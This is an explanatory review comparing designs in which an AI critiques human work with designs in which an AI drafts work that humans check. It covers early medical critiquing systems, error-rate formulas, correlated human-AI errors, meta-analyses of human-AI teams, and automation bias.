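# AI as critic of human work versus AI as author that humans check

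## What the two designs are and where the idea of an AI critic came from

A person and an AI system can share work in two common ways. The person can do the work and have the AI look for faults in it, or the AI can do the work and the person can check it. For example, a doctor can write a prescription and have software screen it for dangerous drug combinations, or software can draft the prescription for the doctor to read and sign. Radiologists, programmers, editors and nurses who answer patients' messages face the same choice.

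The choice of design affects how many errors remain after all the checking. It also affects whether human oversight is meaningful, which requires that some person has the knowledge, time and authority to change a wrong outcome and does change it. A design can do well on one of these and badly on the other. For example, few errors might remain when the machine is very accurate, even if the people who check it do little more than sign. A conscientious expert who stays fully in charge might still make mistakes that the machine would have avoided.

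Many of the AI systems now in these roles are large language models. Developers build such a model by training a program to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, then training it further to follow instructions. The same model can write a discharge letter or list the faults in one that a doctor wrote, so a hospital that buys the model still has to decide which job to give it.

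### Four questions that separate the designs

The designs differ in who produces the first version, who looks for faults, who decides, and what stands if the checker does nothing. In the *critic design*, a person produces the work or decision and an AI looks for faults in it. If the AI raises none, the person's work stands. In the *author design*, an AI produces the work or decision, which stands unless the person checking it makes changes. In a third design, one AI drafts, another criticises the draft, and a person judges.

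| | Critic design | Author design | Third design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the first version? | A person | An AI | An AI |
| Who looks for faults? | An AI | A person | A second AI, then a person |
| Who decides? | A person | A person | A person |
| What stands if the checker does nothing? | The person's work | The AI's work | The first AI's draft |

A person decides in every column, so the common assurance that there is "a human in the loop" does not distinguish the designs. The default in the bottom row is more informative, because it is what the patient gets when the checker does nothing. That happens fairly often, since doctors run out of time and software misses faults that its builders never thought of.

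Under the critic design, a doctor treating a chest infection might overlook the patient's penicillin allergy and order amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. The software compares the order with the patient's record and raises a flag (any fault, gap or warning that a critic reports about a piece of work). The doctor then changes the drug or dismisses the flag. The wrong order still reaches the patient if the doctor dismisses a correct flag or the software never raises one, perhaps because someone recorded the allergy in a free-text note that the software does not search.

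Under the author design, the software misses the same note and drafts the amoxicillin order itself. The doctor reads the draft and signs it unless they remember the allergy. The draft looks as tidy as a correct one would, so nothing on the screen prompts the doctor to look again.

In both designs, an error gets through only when one party makes it and the other fails to stop it. A checker's catch rate is the share of existing errors it finds. The remaining error rate is the share of finished items that still contain an error after all checking. Checking can also add errors. A doctor can abandon the right antibiotic because the AI mistakenly flagged it, or "correct" an AI draft that was fine.

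The two designs differ most in whether the doctor has thought about the case before the check takes place. A critic's flag arrives after the doctor has considered this patient and this drug, whereas a doctor reading a draft may never have thought about the case independently. In *Critiquing systems for decision support*, a review for the Canadian defence research agency, Irandoust (2006) described the second situation as a burden that expert systems place on their users, who must accept or reject a solution they didn't help work out and might not fully understand. Readers of drafts may also become complacent, meaning that they check a machine less carefully than its error rate calls for.

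### Cases that fit badly

Several familiar products are hard to classify under these definitions, usually because of timing. Silverman and Wenig (1993), in *Engineering expert critics for cooperative systems*, distinguished critics that process a whole solution after the user has finished it from critics that interrupt the user along the way, and critics that wait for the user to call them from critics that start unasked. Their everyday example was the spelling checker of the time, which a writer ran on a finished text. This is the clearest example of the critic design, because a complete human version exists before the software does anything.

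Autocomplete is harder to classify. The software proposes the next few words or lines of code, and the person can accept them with a keystroke. If the person ignores the proposal, it disappears, whereas in the author design it would stay. Once the person accepts it, though, the machine's words stay unless somebody changes them, and the person is then checking text the machine wrote. It makes most sense to treat each accepted stretch as a small instance of the author design, and a document or program may contain hundreds of them.

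Some radiology software marks suspicious areas of a scan. The software is a critic if the marks appear only after the radiologist has recorded an opinion. When the marks are on the screen from the start, the software has no independent opinion to criticise, and the radiologist may focus on the marks and skim the rest. Software used this way fits neither design, and findings about it do not necessarily apply to either.

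Other software scores a scan and uses the score to decide whether one or two radiologists will read it. This AI allocates the checking without writing a report, commenting on one, or overriding the radiologists' readings. The classification changes if no human reads the low-scoring scans, because the AI's decision is then final for those patients. That arrangement amounts to an author design without the checker.

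A writer who asks an AI for comments may get back a rewritten text. If the rewrite replaces the original, the AI becomes the author, even though the person wrote the first version. The AI's sentences stay unless the writer changes them, and the writer has to search them for changes of meaning. If the software instead shows its edits as suggestions that take effect only when the writer accepts them, the AI remains a critic that offers repairs as well as pointing out problems. Silverman and Wenig counted such repairs as part of what some critics do.

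The third design is closest to the author design, but a second AI helps the human checker. One AI drafts the amoxicillin order, the second flags the allergy, and the doctor sees both. How much this helps depends on whether the two AIs miss the same problems. If neither searches free-text notes, the second AI will also miss this allergy and will only make the order look more thoroughly checked. Most of the evidence on such arrangements comes from software development, which the section on code review covers.

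### From giving orders to giving criticism

AI critics in medicine date from the early 1980s. The dominant form of medical AI at the time was the expert system, which applied rules gathered from specialists to a description of a case and produced a diagnosis or treatment. With Perry Miller's program ATTENDING, an anaesthetist instead supplied a plan for a particular patient, and the program discussed the plan's risks and the trade-offs between them. Miller (1983) reported in *Medical Plan-Analysis* that the program was being used experimentally to teach trainee anaesthetists.

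Miller objected to programs that simulate a physician's decision-making because in the clinic they have the effect of "trying to tell a physician how to practice medicine". He claimed that criticism had medical, social and medicolegal advantages over instruction. The medical argument concerns trade-offs between risks. In a typical case, an anaesthetist has a patient with asthma who has just eaten. A tube in the windpipe protects the lungs from stomach contents, but it can also set off a spasm of the airways. Competent anaesthetists may weigh these dangers differently, and a program that issues a single plan has to choose between them. A critic can accept either plan and point out its danger.

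The social argument for a critic is that doctors are more likely to use it. *Critiquing* (Gertner, 1994), a dissertation proposal on decision support for trauma surgery, sets out this argument more fully. Physicians had tended to reject systems that they found intrusive, slow or a challenge to their judgment. A critic helps doctors develop their own plans, interrupts only when it detects a significant problem, and leaves them in control. The legal advantage presumably follows from the same arrangement, since a doctor who made a plan and then considered objections to it is more clearly its author, and answerable for it, than one who carried out a computer's plan.

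The cancer program ONCOCIN used both designs at different times. Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues described the problem it addressed at Stanford in *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management*, first published in 1981. Cancer centres treat many patients under protocols, which are detailed written plans for experiments that compare treatments. A protocol often ran to 40 to 60 pages and might involve as many as eight to ten drugs, and a major centre might have 30 to 60 protocols in use. Busy doctors relied on memory for doses and tests, so some patients suffered needless toxicity or got too little treatment, and the experiments lost data.

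ONCOCIN began as a consultant. After examining a patient, the doctor entered the findings at a terminal, and the program used its rules to recommend a treatment and a set of tests. For example, one rule set the dose of certain drug combinations at 75% of the previous dose when a patient restarted after an aborted cycle and the blood counts did not warrant a reduction. The doctor could read an explanation and then approve or modify the recommendation, and the program recorded any changes. By the four questions, this is an author design, because the machine produced the first version and that version stood if the doctor approved it unchanged.

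Curtis Langlotz and Edward Shortliffe then reversed the order. Their 1983 paper, *Adapting a consultation system to critique user plans*, described a version of ONCOCIN in which the doctor proposed the treatment and the program commented on it. Hagglund (1993), in *Introducing expert critiquing systems*, counted their paper among the work that recognised a need to resolve conflicts between an advice-giving program and a reasonably competent user with their own preferences. The conflict arose even in cancer care, where a written protocol supplies something close to an official right answer. As Shortliffe and colleagues had noted, no protocol could spell out a solution for every treatment problem, and doctors filled the gaps with their own judgment.

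By the end of the decade the two arrangements had standard names. In *Critiquing Based on Computer-Stored Medical Records*, van der Lei (1991) distinguished a consultation model, in which the program takes in facts about the patient and generates advice, from a critiquing model, in which the physician also submits his intended decisions and the program agrees or suggests alternatives. Van der Lei's program, HyperCritic, commented on how general practitioners treated high blood pressure. It took all its information from the electronic medical record, without asking the doctor questions, as many present-day warning systems do.

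Van der Lei argued that any critic of a treatment has to reconstruct what the treating doctor was trying to achieve, and working from the record showed that this is difficult. If a doctor halves the dose of a blood-pressure drug, it could be a mistake or a sensible response to a patient's complaint of dizziness, and the record may contain the new dose without the complaint. A critic that guesses the intention wrongly produces a false alarm even if its medical knowledge is perfect. A program that writes its own plan avoids this problem, but the doctor who checks the plan has to work out the program's reasons.

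### Why build a critic if the machine is better?

The early arguments for AI critics were mostly about acceptance and control. These are reasonable arguments, but they don't show that a critic leaves fewer errors, and some early data suggested the opposite. Gertner worked on TraumAID, a program for managing gunshot and stab wounds to the chest and abdomen. Expert judges compared its plans with the care 97 patients had actually received. They rated the doctors' care unacceptable in 14 cases (14%) and the program's plans unacceptable in 4 (4%). The doctors' common errors were risky and unjustified diagnostic procedures, omitted treatments, and delays in urgent treatment.

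On those figures, the judges would have rated a surgeon higher for simply carrying out the program's plans. Gertner nevertheless proposed to turn the program into a critic, partly for reasons other than doctors' pride. A printed plan doesn't help a surgeon who has chosen a different course, which may be when help matters. A critic can respond to the course the surgeon has chosen. If a resident orders a CT scan for a bleeding patient, for example, it can point out that a plain X-ray would supply the same information sooner.

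This argument is good for surgeons who were going to overrule the machine anyway. It is weaker where people readily follow a machine's plan, and there the 14 against 4 result is some evidence against the critic design. The judges also compared the program's plans with the care doctors gave unaided. They did not compare the two designs with a human working in each, and a doctor who edits a good plan can make it worse.

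There were also engineering reasons for and against building a critic. Hagglund observed that a critic is typically harder to build than an ordinary expert system for the same task, because it needs enough knowledge to reach a preferred solution and must also handle the many other solutions that users might propose. But a critic can be useful with only partial knowledge, long before a program that must produce whole solutions would be.

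Critics take one of two approaches, differential or analytical. A differential critic works out its own answer and compares the user's with it. Silverman and Wenig described the component that makes this comparison. It isolates the differences, decides which are worth bothering the user about, and finds the least disruptive way to explain them. A differential critic is therefore also an author, though it doesn't show the user its draft. An analytical critic examines particular aspects of the user's work without solving the whole problem, much as a spelling checker can find a misspelt word in a memo it could not write.

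The meaning of a missing flag therefore depends on the kind of critic. If a differential critic with good knowledge raises no flag, that suggests a second solver reached much the same answer. If a narrow analytical critic raises none, the work has only passed the few tests the critic's builders included. A program that checks prescriptions only for allergies will not flag a tenfold overdose, and a doctor who treats the lack of a flag as approval is worse off than one who knows how little the program checks.

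### Measuring whether a critic helps

Experiments on critics use a few statistical terms, including sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 prescriptions past an AI critic, and the critic flags 40 of the 50 that contain an error. Its sensitivity, or catch rate, is the share of real faults that it flags, which is 80%. Its specificity is the share of sound items that it correctly passes, which is 90% if it passes 855 of the 950 sound prescriptions. The other 95 are false alarms, so even with a specificity of 90%, only 40 of the 135 flags the pharmacist sees are right.

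Researchers prefer to test whether people do better with the AI than without it by running a randomised trial, in which chance decides who works with the AI. Apart from chance differences, the groups then differ only in whether they use it. If doctors chose for themselves, the keenest or most careful might pick the AI and make it look better than it is.

A confidence interval allows for that luck by giving a range for the true value. In the example, 40 catches out of 50 give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. Over many repetitions, intervals calculated this way contain the true value 95 times in 100. When the interval for a difference between two groups includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference.

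The best-known early test of an AI critic was in blood banking. Before a transfusion, laboratory staff have to know whether the patient's blood contains antibodies that would attack a donor's red cells. A technologist tests the patient's blood against a panel of cells with known markers and works out, largely by elimination, which antibodies would explain the reactions. This takes many small inferences, and wrongly excluding one antibody can make the answer wrong.

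Stephanie Guerlain, Philip Smith and their colleagues at Ohio State University built a critic for antibody identification. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (1995), they compared two groups of medical technologists on four cases, one group with the critic and one with no decision support. The group with the critic misdiagnosed significantly less often (p < 0.000005). If the critic had made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance fewer than five times in a million.

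One of the four cases was deliberately set partly outside the program's competence to test for brittleness, the tendency of automation to work well in situations its designers foresaw and fail badly elsewhere. *Human-Automation Interaction Strategies* (Guerlain, 2002) lists brittleness and the loss of human skill among the classic problems of automation. When a program does part of the work, its users often fail to recover if its reasoning goes wrong. With the critic, performance on the difficult case still tended to improve.

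Guerlain and colleagues' explanation was that technologists who solve the case themselves get each comment about a step they have just taken, so they have grounds for judging it. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the main result. It is a "trend" from a single case, and in a statistical report that word usually means a difference in the hoped-for direction that is too weak to rule out chance. The control group also had no computer help, so the experiment shows that technologists did better with a critic than alone, but it didn't test whether they would do better with a critic than with an AI author.

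A pilot study from the same decade, which the journal *Immunohematology* put online much later, came closer to that comparison. In *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (2020) gave 32 certified technologists a computer that either completed subtasks on request or monitored their whole analysis and criticised it. Technologists whose computer completed subtasks made 29% more errors than those whose computer criticised their work, or about 13 errors for every 10.

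This is direct evidence in favour of the critic, though it comes from a small study of one laboratory task. The program it was compared with did less than a full AI author would, because the technologists chose when to hand over a step and still drew the final conclusion themselves. Handing over the whole case might have made them even less attentive. But the program was a rule-based system from the 1990s with known gaps in its knowledge. A far more accurate drafter leaves its checkers fewer errors to miss, and if it is accurate enough, this can outweigh the benefit of having the technologist think the case through first.

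## How to calculate which design leaves fewer errors

Simple arithmetic shows how accurate an AI author must be to leave fewer errors than an AI critic. In this invented example, doctors at a hospital get 10% of their prescriptions wrong, or 100 in every 1,000. An AI critic flags 70 of the 100 errors. The doctors act on 60% of these flags, so they fix 42 errors and 58 remain. They also follow a few false flags and introduce errors into 3 correct prescriptions. The critic design therefore leaves 61 errors in 1,000 prescriptions, or 6.1%.

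Now suppose the hospital has the AI write the prescriptions, and the AI also gets 10% wrong. The doctors who review its drafts catch 30 of the 100 errors and spoil 3 sound drafts, which leaves 73 errors, or 7.3%. The critic design leaves fewer errors in this case. But if the AI gets only 4% wrong and the doctors still catch 30% of its errors, they catch 12 of 40 and spoil 3 sound drafts. That leaves 31 errors, or 3.1%, about half of what the critic design leaves.

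### The two formulas

With letters in place of the invented numbers, the remaining error rates are:

- Critic design: *h*(1 − *s* × *u*) + *f*
- Author design: *a*(1 − *d*) + *n*

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *h* | Share of items the person gets wrong | 10% |
| *s* | Share of those errors that the AI flags | 0.7 |
| *u* | Share of correct flags that the person acts on | 0.6 |
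| *f* | New errors from false flags, as a share of all items | 0.3% |
| *a* | Share of items the AI gets wrong | 10% or 4% |
| *d* | Share of the AI's errors that the reviewer catches | 0.3 |
| *n* | New errors the reviewer adds, as a share of all items | 0.3% |

With these values, the two expressions are equal when *a* is about 8.3%, so an AI author needs to be only slightly more accurate than the doctors to leave fewer errors than the critic design. If the person and the AI are equally accurate and *f* equals *n*, the critic design leaves fewer errors when *s* × *u* is greater than *d*. In the example, the critic design corrects 42% of the original errors and the author design corrects 30%.

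The critic design also limits how much a better AI can reduce errors, because doctors don't act on every flag. If they acted on only 60% of flags, 4% of prescriptions would still be wrong even if the AI flagged every error and never raised a false alarm. Under the author design, a perfect AI would leave only the errors that reviewers add. Reviewers who signed every draft unread would neither catch errors nor add them, so an AI with a 4% error rate would leave 4% of prescriptions wrong. That is still better than the critic design's 6.1%, but the hospital would have no meaningful oversight.

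An AI that writes better prescriptions should also be better at finding faults in them, so a fairer comparison improves the critic as well as the author. Suppose the critic is differential, meaning that it compares its own answer with the doctor's. If it is wrong 4% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the doctors', it will have the right answer for about 96% of the prescriptions they get wrong. The critic design then leaves errors in about 4.5% of prescriptions, against 3.1% for the author design. For the critic design to match the author design, doctors would have to act on 75% of the correct flags instead of 60%. Radiologists in breast cancer screening often overrule correct flags, as a later section shows, so a critic's benefit may depend more on how people respond to its flags than on how many errors it finds.

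Realistic values for these quantities are scarce. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran the papers through leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. Planted errors may differ from the ones scientists make, so these catch rates only approximate *s*. Pooling several critics raises *s* but probably also adds false flags, which Litvak did not measure.

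*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) provides some evidence on false flags. In the study, 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. They judged 92.3% of the top-rated human reviewer's criticisms correct. The three AI reviewers scored 6 to 10 percentage points lower, so the scientists judged roughly one AI criticism in six wrong. The damage depends on how readily authors follow bad advice. If a critic raised 30 false flags per 1,000 prescriptions and doctors followed one in ten, they would spoil 3 correct prescriptions, as in the example.

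AI tools already match or beat professionals on some tasks, so *a* can be lower than *h*. Fortune (2025) reported a test of legal research in which lawyers scored 69% and four AI tools scored between 74% and 78%. Critics faulted the test for leaving out several widely used legal tools, and its scores covered more than accuracy. But a similar gap in error rates would be wide enough to matter, because the break-even point in the example is less than two percentage points below the doctors' error rate.

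### When the person and the AI find the same cases hard

People make many of their errors on hard cases, and some of these are hard for the AI too. This lowers *s*, which covers only the errors people make. An AI can do very well on a general test and still miss many of its users' errors.

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) gives a formula for software that marks suspicious features on mammograms. If the reader and the software examine a mammogram separately, the chance that both miss a cancer is the product of their miss rates plus a covariance. The covariance is positive if they tend to miss the same cancers and negative if each tends to find what the other misses.

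In the prescription example, the doctors and the AI might each be wrong on 10% of cases. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 1%. The AI would be right on nine-tenths of the cases the doctors got wrong, and *s* could be 0.9. If the covariance between their errors adds two percentage points, both are wrong on 3%, and *s* falls to 0.7 (assuming they make the same mistake when both are wrong). The AI is as accurate as before, but the critic design now leaves 6.1% of prescriptions wrong instead of 4.9%. For the same reason, Strigini and colleagues argued that software could be very useful if it were especially good at detecting the cancers readers find hardest, even if it were much worse at most others.

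A Norwegian study shows how far apart the two catch rates can be. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, ran a commercial AI system on about a million examinations that two radiologists had already read. When set to flag the most suspicious 10% of examinations, the system flagged 92.8% of the cancers found at screening but only 38.2% of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. At a stricter setting that flagged 3% of examinations, the figures were 81.5% and 19.0%. A hospital that used 92.8% as its estimate of *s* would greatly overrate the critic, because radiologists had already found those cancers without it.

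Some interval cancers are not readers' mistakes. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the earlier images from 46 interval cancers and classified 19 (41%) as true negatives, with no visible cancer. If the same share held in Norway, and all the AI's flags fell on visible cancers, the AI would have flagged about 65% of the visible ones. This correction is rough because it comes from a small study that used a different imaging method, but 65% is still well below 92.8%.

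Language models share difficulties with people too. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* compared OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with clinicians on 300 items about psychiatric symptoms. On 42 items, more than 70% of the clinicians were wrong, and 30 of those items were also hard for the model. The model got 84 of the 300 items wrong, so if its errors had been unrelated to the clinicians', it would have missed only about 12 of the 42. As a critic, it would have been little help on most of the items where clinicians needed it.

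Asking a model to think differently from people may not solve the problem of overlapping errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people's and language models' forecasting errors were positively correlated. The study prompted the models to predict and correct human errors, to argue against the human view, and to rely on different information, but none of these prompts reliably produced the intended pattern of errors. Correlated errors also reduce how much AI assistance helps. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), it helped less on a book-review task, where the AI's errors overlapped more with people's, than on the other tasks.

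*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves that a method that combines two opinions according to each party's confidence can be more accurate than both parties only if the correlation between their errors is below a threshold. The threshold is 0.8 when both are right 80% of the time, and it falls toward zero as their accuracy approaches 100%. So even a modest correlation between their errors can cancel the benefit of pairing an excellent doctor with an excellent AI.

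Overlapping errors also make agreement look more reassuring than it is. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats an AI's agreement as independent confirmation when the two opinions overlap. If a doctor and an AI are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no decisions and their errors are unrelated, about 1.2% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If they are both wrong on the same 3% of cases, as above, the figure is about 3.5%. When the critic raises no objection, a doctor who assumes the errors are unrelated would then be almost three times as likely to be wrong as they think.

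Overlap limits the author design in the same way, since a reviewer may not recognise an error they would have made themselves. But people know some things that models miss. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* reports that language models failed to list the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. Individual physicians named it in 30% to 38% of those cases. This suggests that a physician who works out the diagnosis independently might catch about that share of the models' errors, though one who starts from the model's answer could do worse.

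### The reviewer's catch rate can change with the AI

The calculations so far kept *d* at 0.3 however good the AI was. In practice, people may check less as they come to trust it, for reasons the next section covers. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a simple model to show that even a perfectly sensible reviewer would do this to some extent. Suppose it takes five minutes on average to find an error if there is one, ten minutes to repair it, and ten hours to deal with it later if nobody catches it. The reviewer checks each draft until another minute of checking would save less than a minute on average.

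Under these assumptions, errors get through in about 0.85% of drafts whether the AI is wrong 10% of the time or 2%, because the reviewer's catch rate falls from about 92% to 58% as the AI improves. The better AI saves checking time but doesn't reduce the errors that remain. Those errors start to fall only when the AI's own error rate drops below 0.85%, where checking is no longer worthwhile.

Misplaced trust has a much larger effect. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time and the reviewer believes the figure is 1%, then in this model errors get through in about 8.5% of drafts, a catch rate of only 15%. Lijo tested the prediction with an AI reviewer that checked figures in short business briefs against company filings. The reviewer missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs when it worked from an error rate ten times too low, and in none when it had the true rate. The experiment involved no human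 reviewers, so it supports the model's logic more than any particular catch rate for people.

To be 95% confident that the AI's true error rate is below 0.85%, somebody would have to audit about 352 drafts and find no errors. A hospital that wants to rely on light review needs this evidence from its own kind of case, so it has to check many drafts carefully first.

An organisation may also accept a few more errors to save time. Lijo proposed calculating how large the loss from each error would have to be to cancel out the time saved. If an AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors in every 100 tasks, it saves time overall only if each extra error takes less than 600 minutes to fix. This trade-off may be acceptable when the error is a wrong colour on a slide, but not when it is a wrong dose.

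### Do people improve on a stronger AI?

Human review reduces errors only if reviewers remove more than they add. In the prescription example, reviewers who catch 30% of the AI's errors and introduce errors into 0.3% of drafts add more errors than they remove once the AI's error rate is below 1%. Experiments suggest that people often make a stronger AI's results worse even when its error rate is much higher than 1%.

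The main evidence is a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. To compare results across different tasks, the meta-analysis used Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

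On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The size and direction of this second difference depended on the task and on which party was stronger:

| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
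| Creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| AI stronger than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People stronger than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |

The gain for creating content is uncertain because its confidence interval includes zero, but the difference between creating and deciding was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that creative tasks let people supply the ideas while the AI fills in routine material. In the decision tasks, the person and the AI usually each made the whole decision, and then the person chose between the two answers.

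That choice may explain why relative strength matters so much. The meta-analysis describes an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which people saw an AI's answers on several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. The people identifying birds apparently knew enough to tell when the AI was wrong, whereas those judging hotel reviews overruled it too often when it was right.

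By the author formula, people who worked with the AI on hotel reviews added four percentage points more error than they removed, while on the birds they removed 17 points more than they added. The result a hospital should expect depends on whether its doctors are better than its AI at the task, which can differ between tasks in the same clinic.

These results support the claim that people can make a strong AI's work worse. They do not show that the author design leaves fewer errors than the critic design. In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which resembles the author design, but the AI's answer was not usually the default. A critic design can also leave more errors than a strong AI working alone. In the example, it left 6.1% of prescriptions wrong, while the AI alone would have left 4%.

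The results also show how easily an organisation could misjudge its own system. When the AI was stronger than the people, those who used it did much better (by 0.74) than those who worked unaided. A hospital that compared only these two groups would conclude that the arrangement was a success and miss that the AI had done better alone, as later sections report for some diagnostic tasks.

### Stronger models, similar finished work

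If people pull a strong AI's work down towards their own level, better models might not produce better finished work. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), Yale economist Ali Merali tested this by randomly assigning more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 language models or with no AI. Experienced professionals graded the results out of 7. They also graded answers that the models produced alone on the analysis and writing tasks, which required no outside tools.

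On those tasks, people without AI averaged 3.52 and people with AI averaged 4.34. The models' own grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the best models scored above 6. But people scored about 4.3 whether they used the best models or the weakest.

Given its standard error, the estimate for assisted work is compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.33 points to a gain of about 0.27 for each tenfold increase in computing power. Even the top of that range is well below the half-point gain the models made alone. Grades did rise with the models' release dates, but that analysis included people without AI as the starting point, so part of the rise comes from having any AI at all.

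Merali concluded that people improved the weaker models' work and made the strongest models' work worse, but participants could use the chatbot however they liked. Nobody gave them a finished answer to approve, and some may never have seen the answer for which the model scored a 6. They may have asked for help with only part of the task, or rewritten good material in their own words. So the experiment doesn't measure how many errors a reviewer catches or adds under a strict author design. It does suggest that a better model won't necessarily improve the final work if people can use little of what it produces.

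The flat result for consultants and analysts does not hold for all work that people do with AI. An earlier paper with the same main title, Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), gave 300 professional translators 1,800 tasks. Their finished translations improved by 0.25 points out of 7 for every tenfold increase in the model's computing power, and they worked faster too. This may be because a model's translation is already a complete draft, and translators have little reason to discard a good one. If so, their task was closer to the author design than the consultants' tasks were.

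### Objections to the evidence

The 2024 meta-analysis covered experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which did not involve generative AI, so one objection is that its AI systems are out of date. The same researchers have since repeated the work with only generative AI experiments in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers with 1,955 results. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Without the outlying experiments, the gap was 0.20.

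This answers much of the objection, because the two analyses share almost no studies. But the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, and experiments that measure an AI alone may differ from those that don't. The update also included only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models it covers were probably older than those in use by late 2026. A classroom exercise with a newer system had a broadly similar result. Khajehpour and Pina (2026), in *Human, AI, or both?*, found that reports by GPT-5 alone and by students working with it were of similar quality on average, but only 11 groups took part.

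Another objection is that most of the experiments had one right answer. About 85% of the results in the 2024 meta-analysis came from tasks where people chose between set options. Those results apply better to a question such as whether a patient is allergic to a drug than to a letter about a cancer diagnosis, which can be accurate but badly judged, or kind but incomplete. The formulas are harder to apply to such a letter because two competent doctors may disagree about whether it contains an error.

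Average accuracy also counts all errors equally. Vaccaro and colleagues pointed out that in fields such as radiology, it may be worth keeping people involved if they prevent rare but very harmful errors, even when the AI is more accurate overall. The same applies to choosing between the critic and author designs. If the author design leaves 31 errors, two of them fatal, and the critic design leaves 61, none of them fatal, few hospitals would choose the author design. A fair comparison would include a separate remaining error rate for serious errors.

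Finally, only 3 of the 106 experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their average result was a gain of 0.22 over the better party alone, but the confidence interval, from −0.42 to +0.87, is too wide to show whether dividing the work helped. In the 2026 update, experiments with some division of labour had better results, although the analysis was exploratory and those experiments may have differed in other ways. A hospital could divide the work by having software check every prescription for allergies and dose limits while the doctor chooses the treatment. This is still a critic design, but the AI does only the checks it does better than the doctor. An average over systems in which both parties made the whole decision is therefore a poor guide to how well it would work.

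## Complacency and automation bias

In the prescription example, doctors who reviewed the AI's drafts caught only 30% of its errors. Competent people can miss that many because they check too little (complacency) or because they give the machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants (automation bias). A doctor is complacent if she signs an AI's amoxicillin order without opening the patient's record. If she opens the record, sees a note about penicillin allergy and assumes the order is justified anyway, she shows automation bias. Researchers first studied both problems in aviation.

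Researchers had mostly treated complacency and automation bias separately until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found that complacency occurs when people have several things to do at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Automation bias concerns decisions that people make with an imperfect aid, but Parasuraman and Manzey argued that attention plays a large part in it too. Someone who never looks at contrary evidence can't weigh it. The distinction is still useful, because extra time might help a doctor who never opened a patient's record and do nothing for one who read it and deferred to the software.

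### Omission and commission errors

People who rely on an automated aid make two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not point it out, and a commission error is following wrong advice from the machine. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes in more detail what appears to be the same experiment.

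Eighty students each used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, which happened 100 times over eight trials. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid sometimes failed, but said the gauges and map were always right. The aid missed six events and gave wrong instructions on six others.

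On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

In their abstract, Skitka and colleagues wrote that the unaided students outperformed the others. That is true of the events on which the aid failed, but the scores in the NASA report show the opposite for the task as a whole:

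| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" is the unaided students' total minus their other scores.) The aid reduced errors from about 16 to 11 in every 100 events, even after counting the new errors that it caused. But the students who used it were right on 88.7 events, barely more than the 88 that the aid got right by itself. They corrected 5.6 of its 12 errors, a catch rate of 47% in the author formula, and went wrong on 5.0 of the events where it was right. The students' job was much like a reviewer's, although the experiment was not a strict author design, because nothing happened until the student pressed a button.

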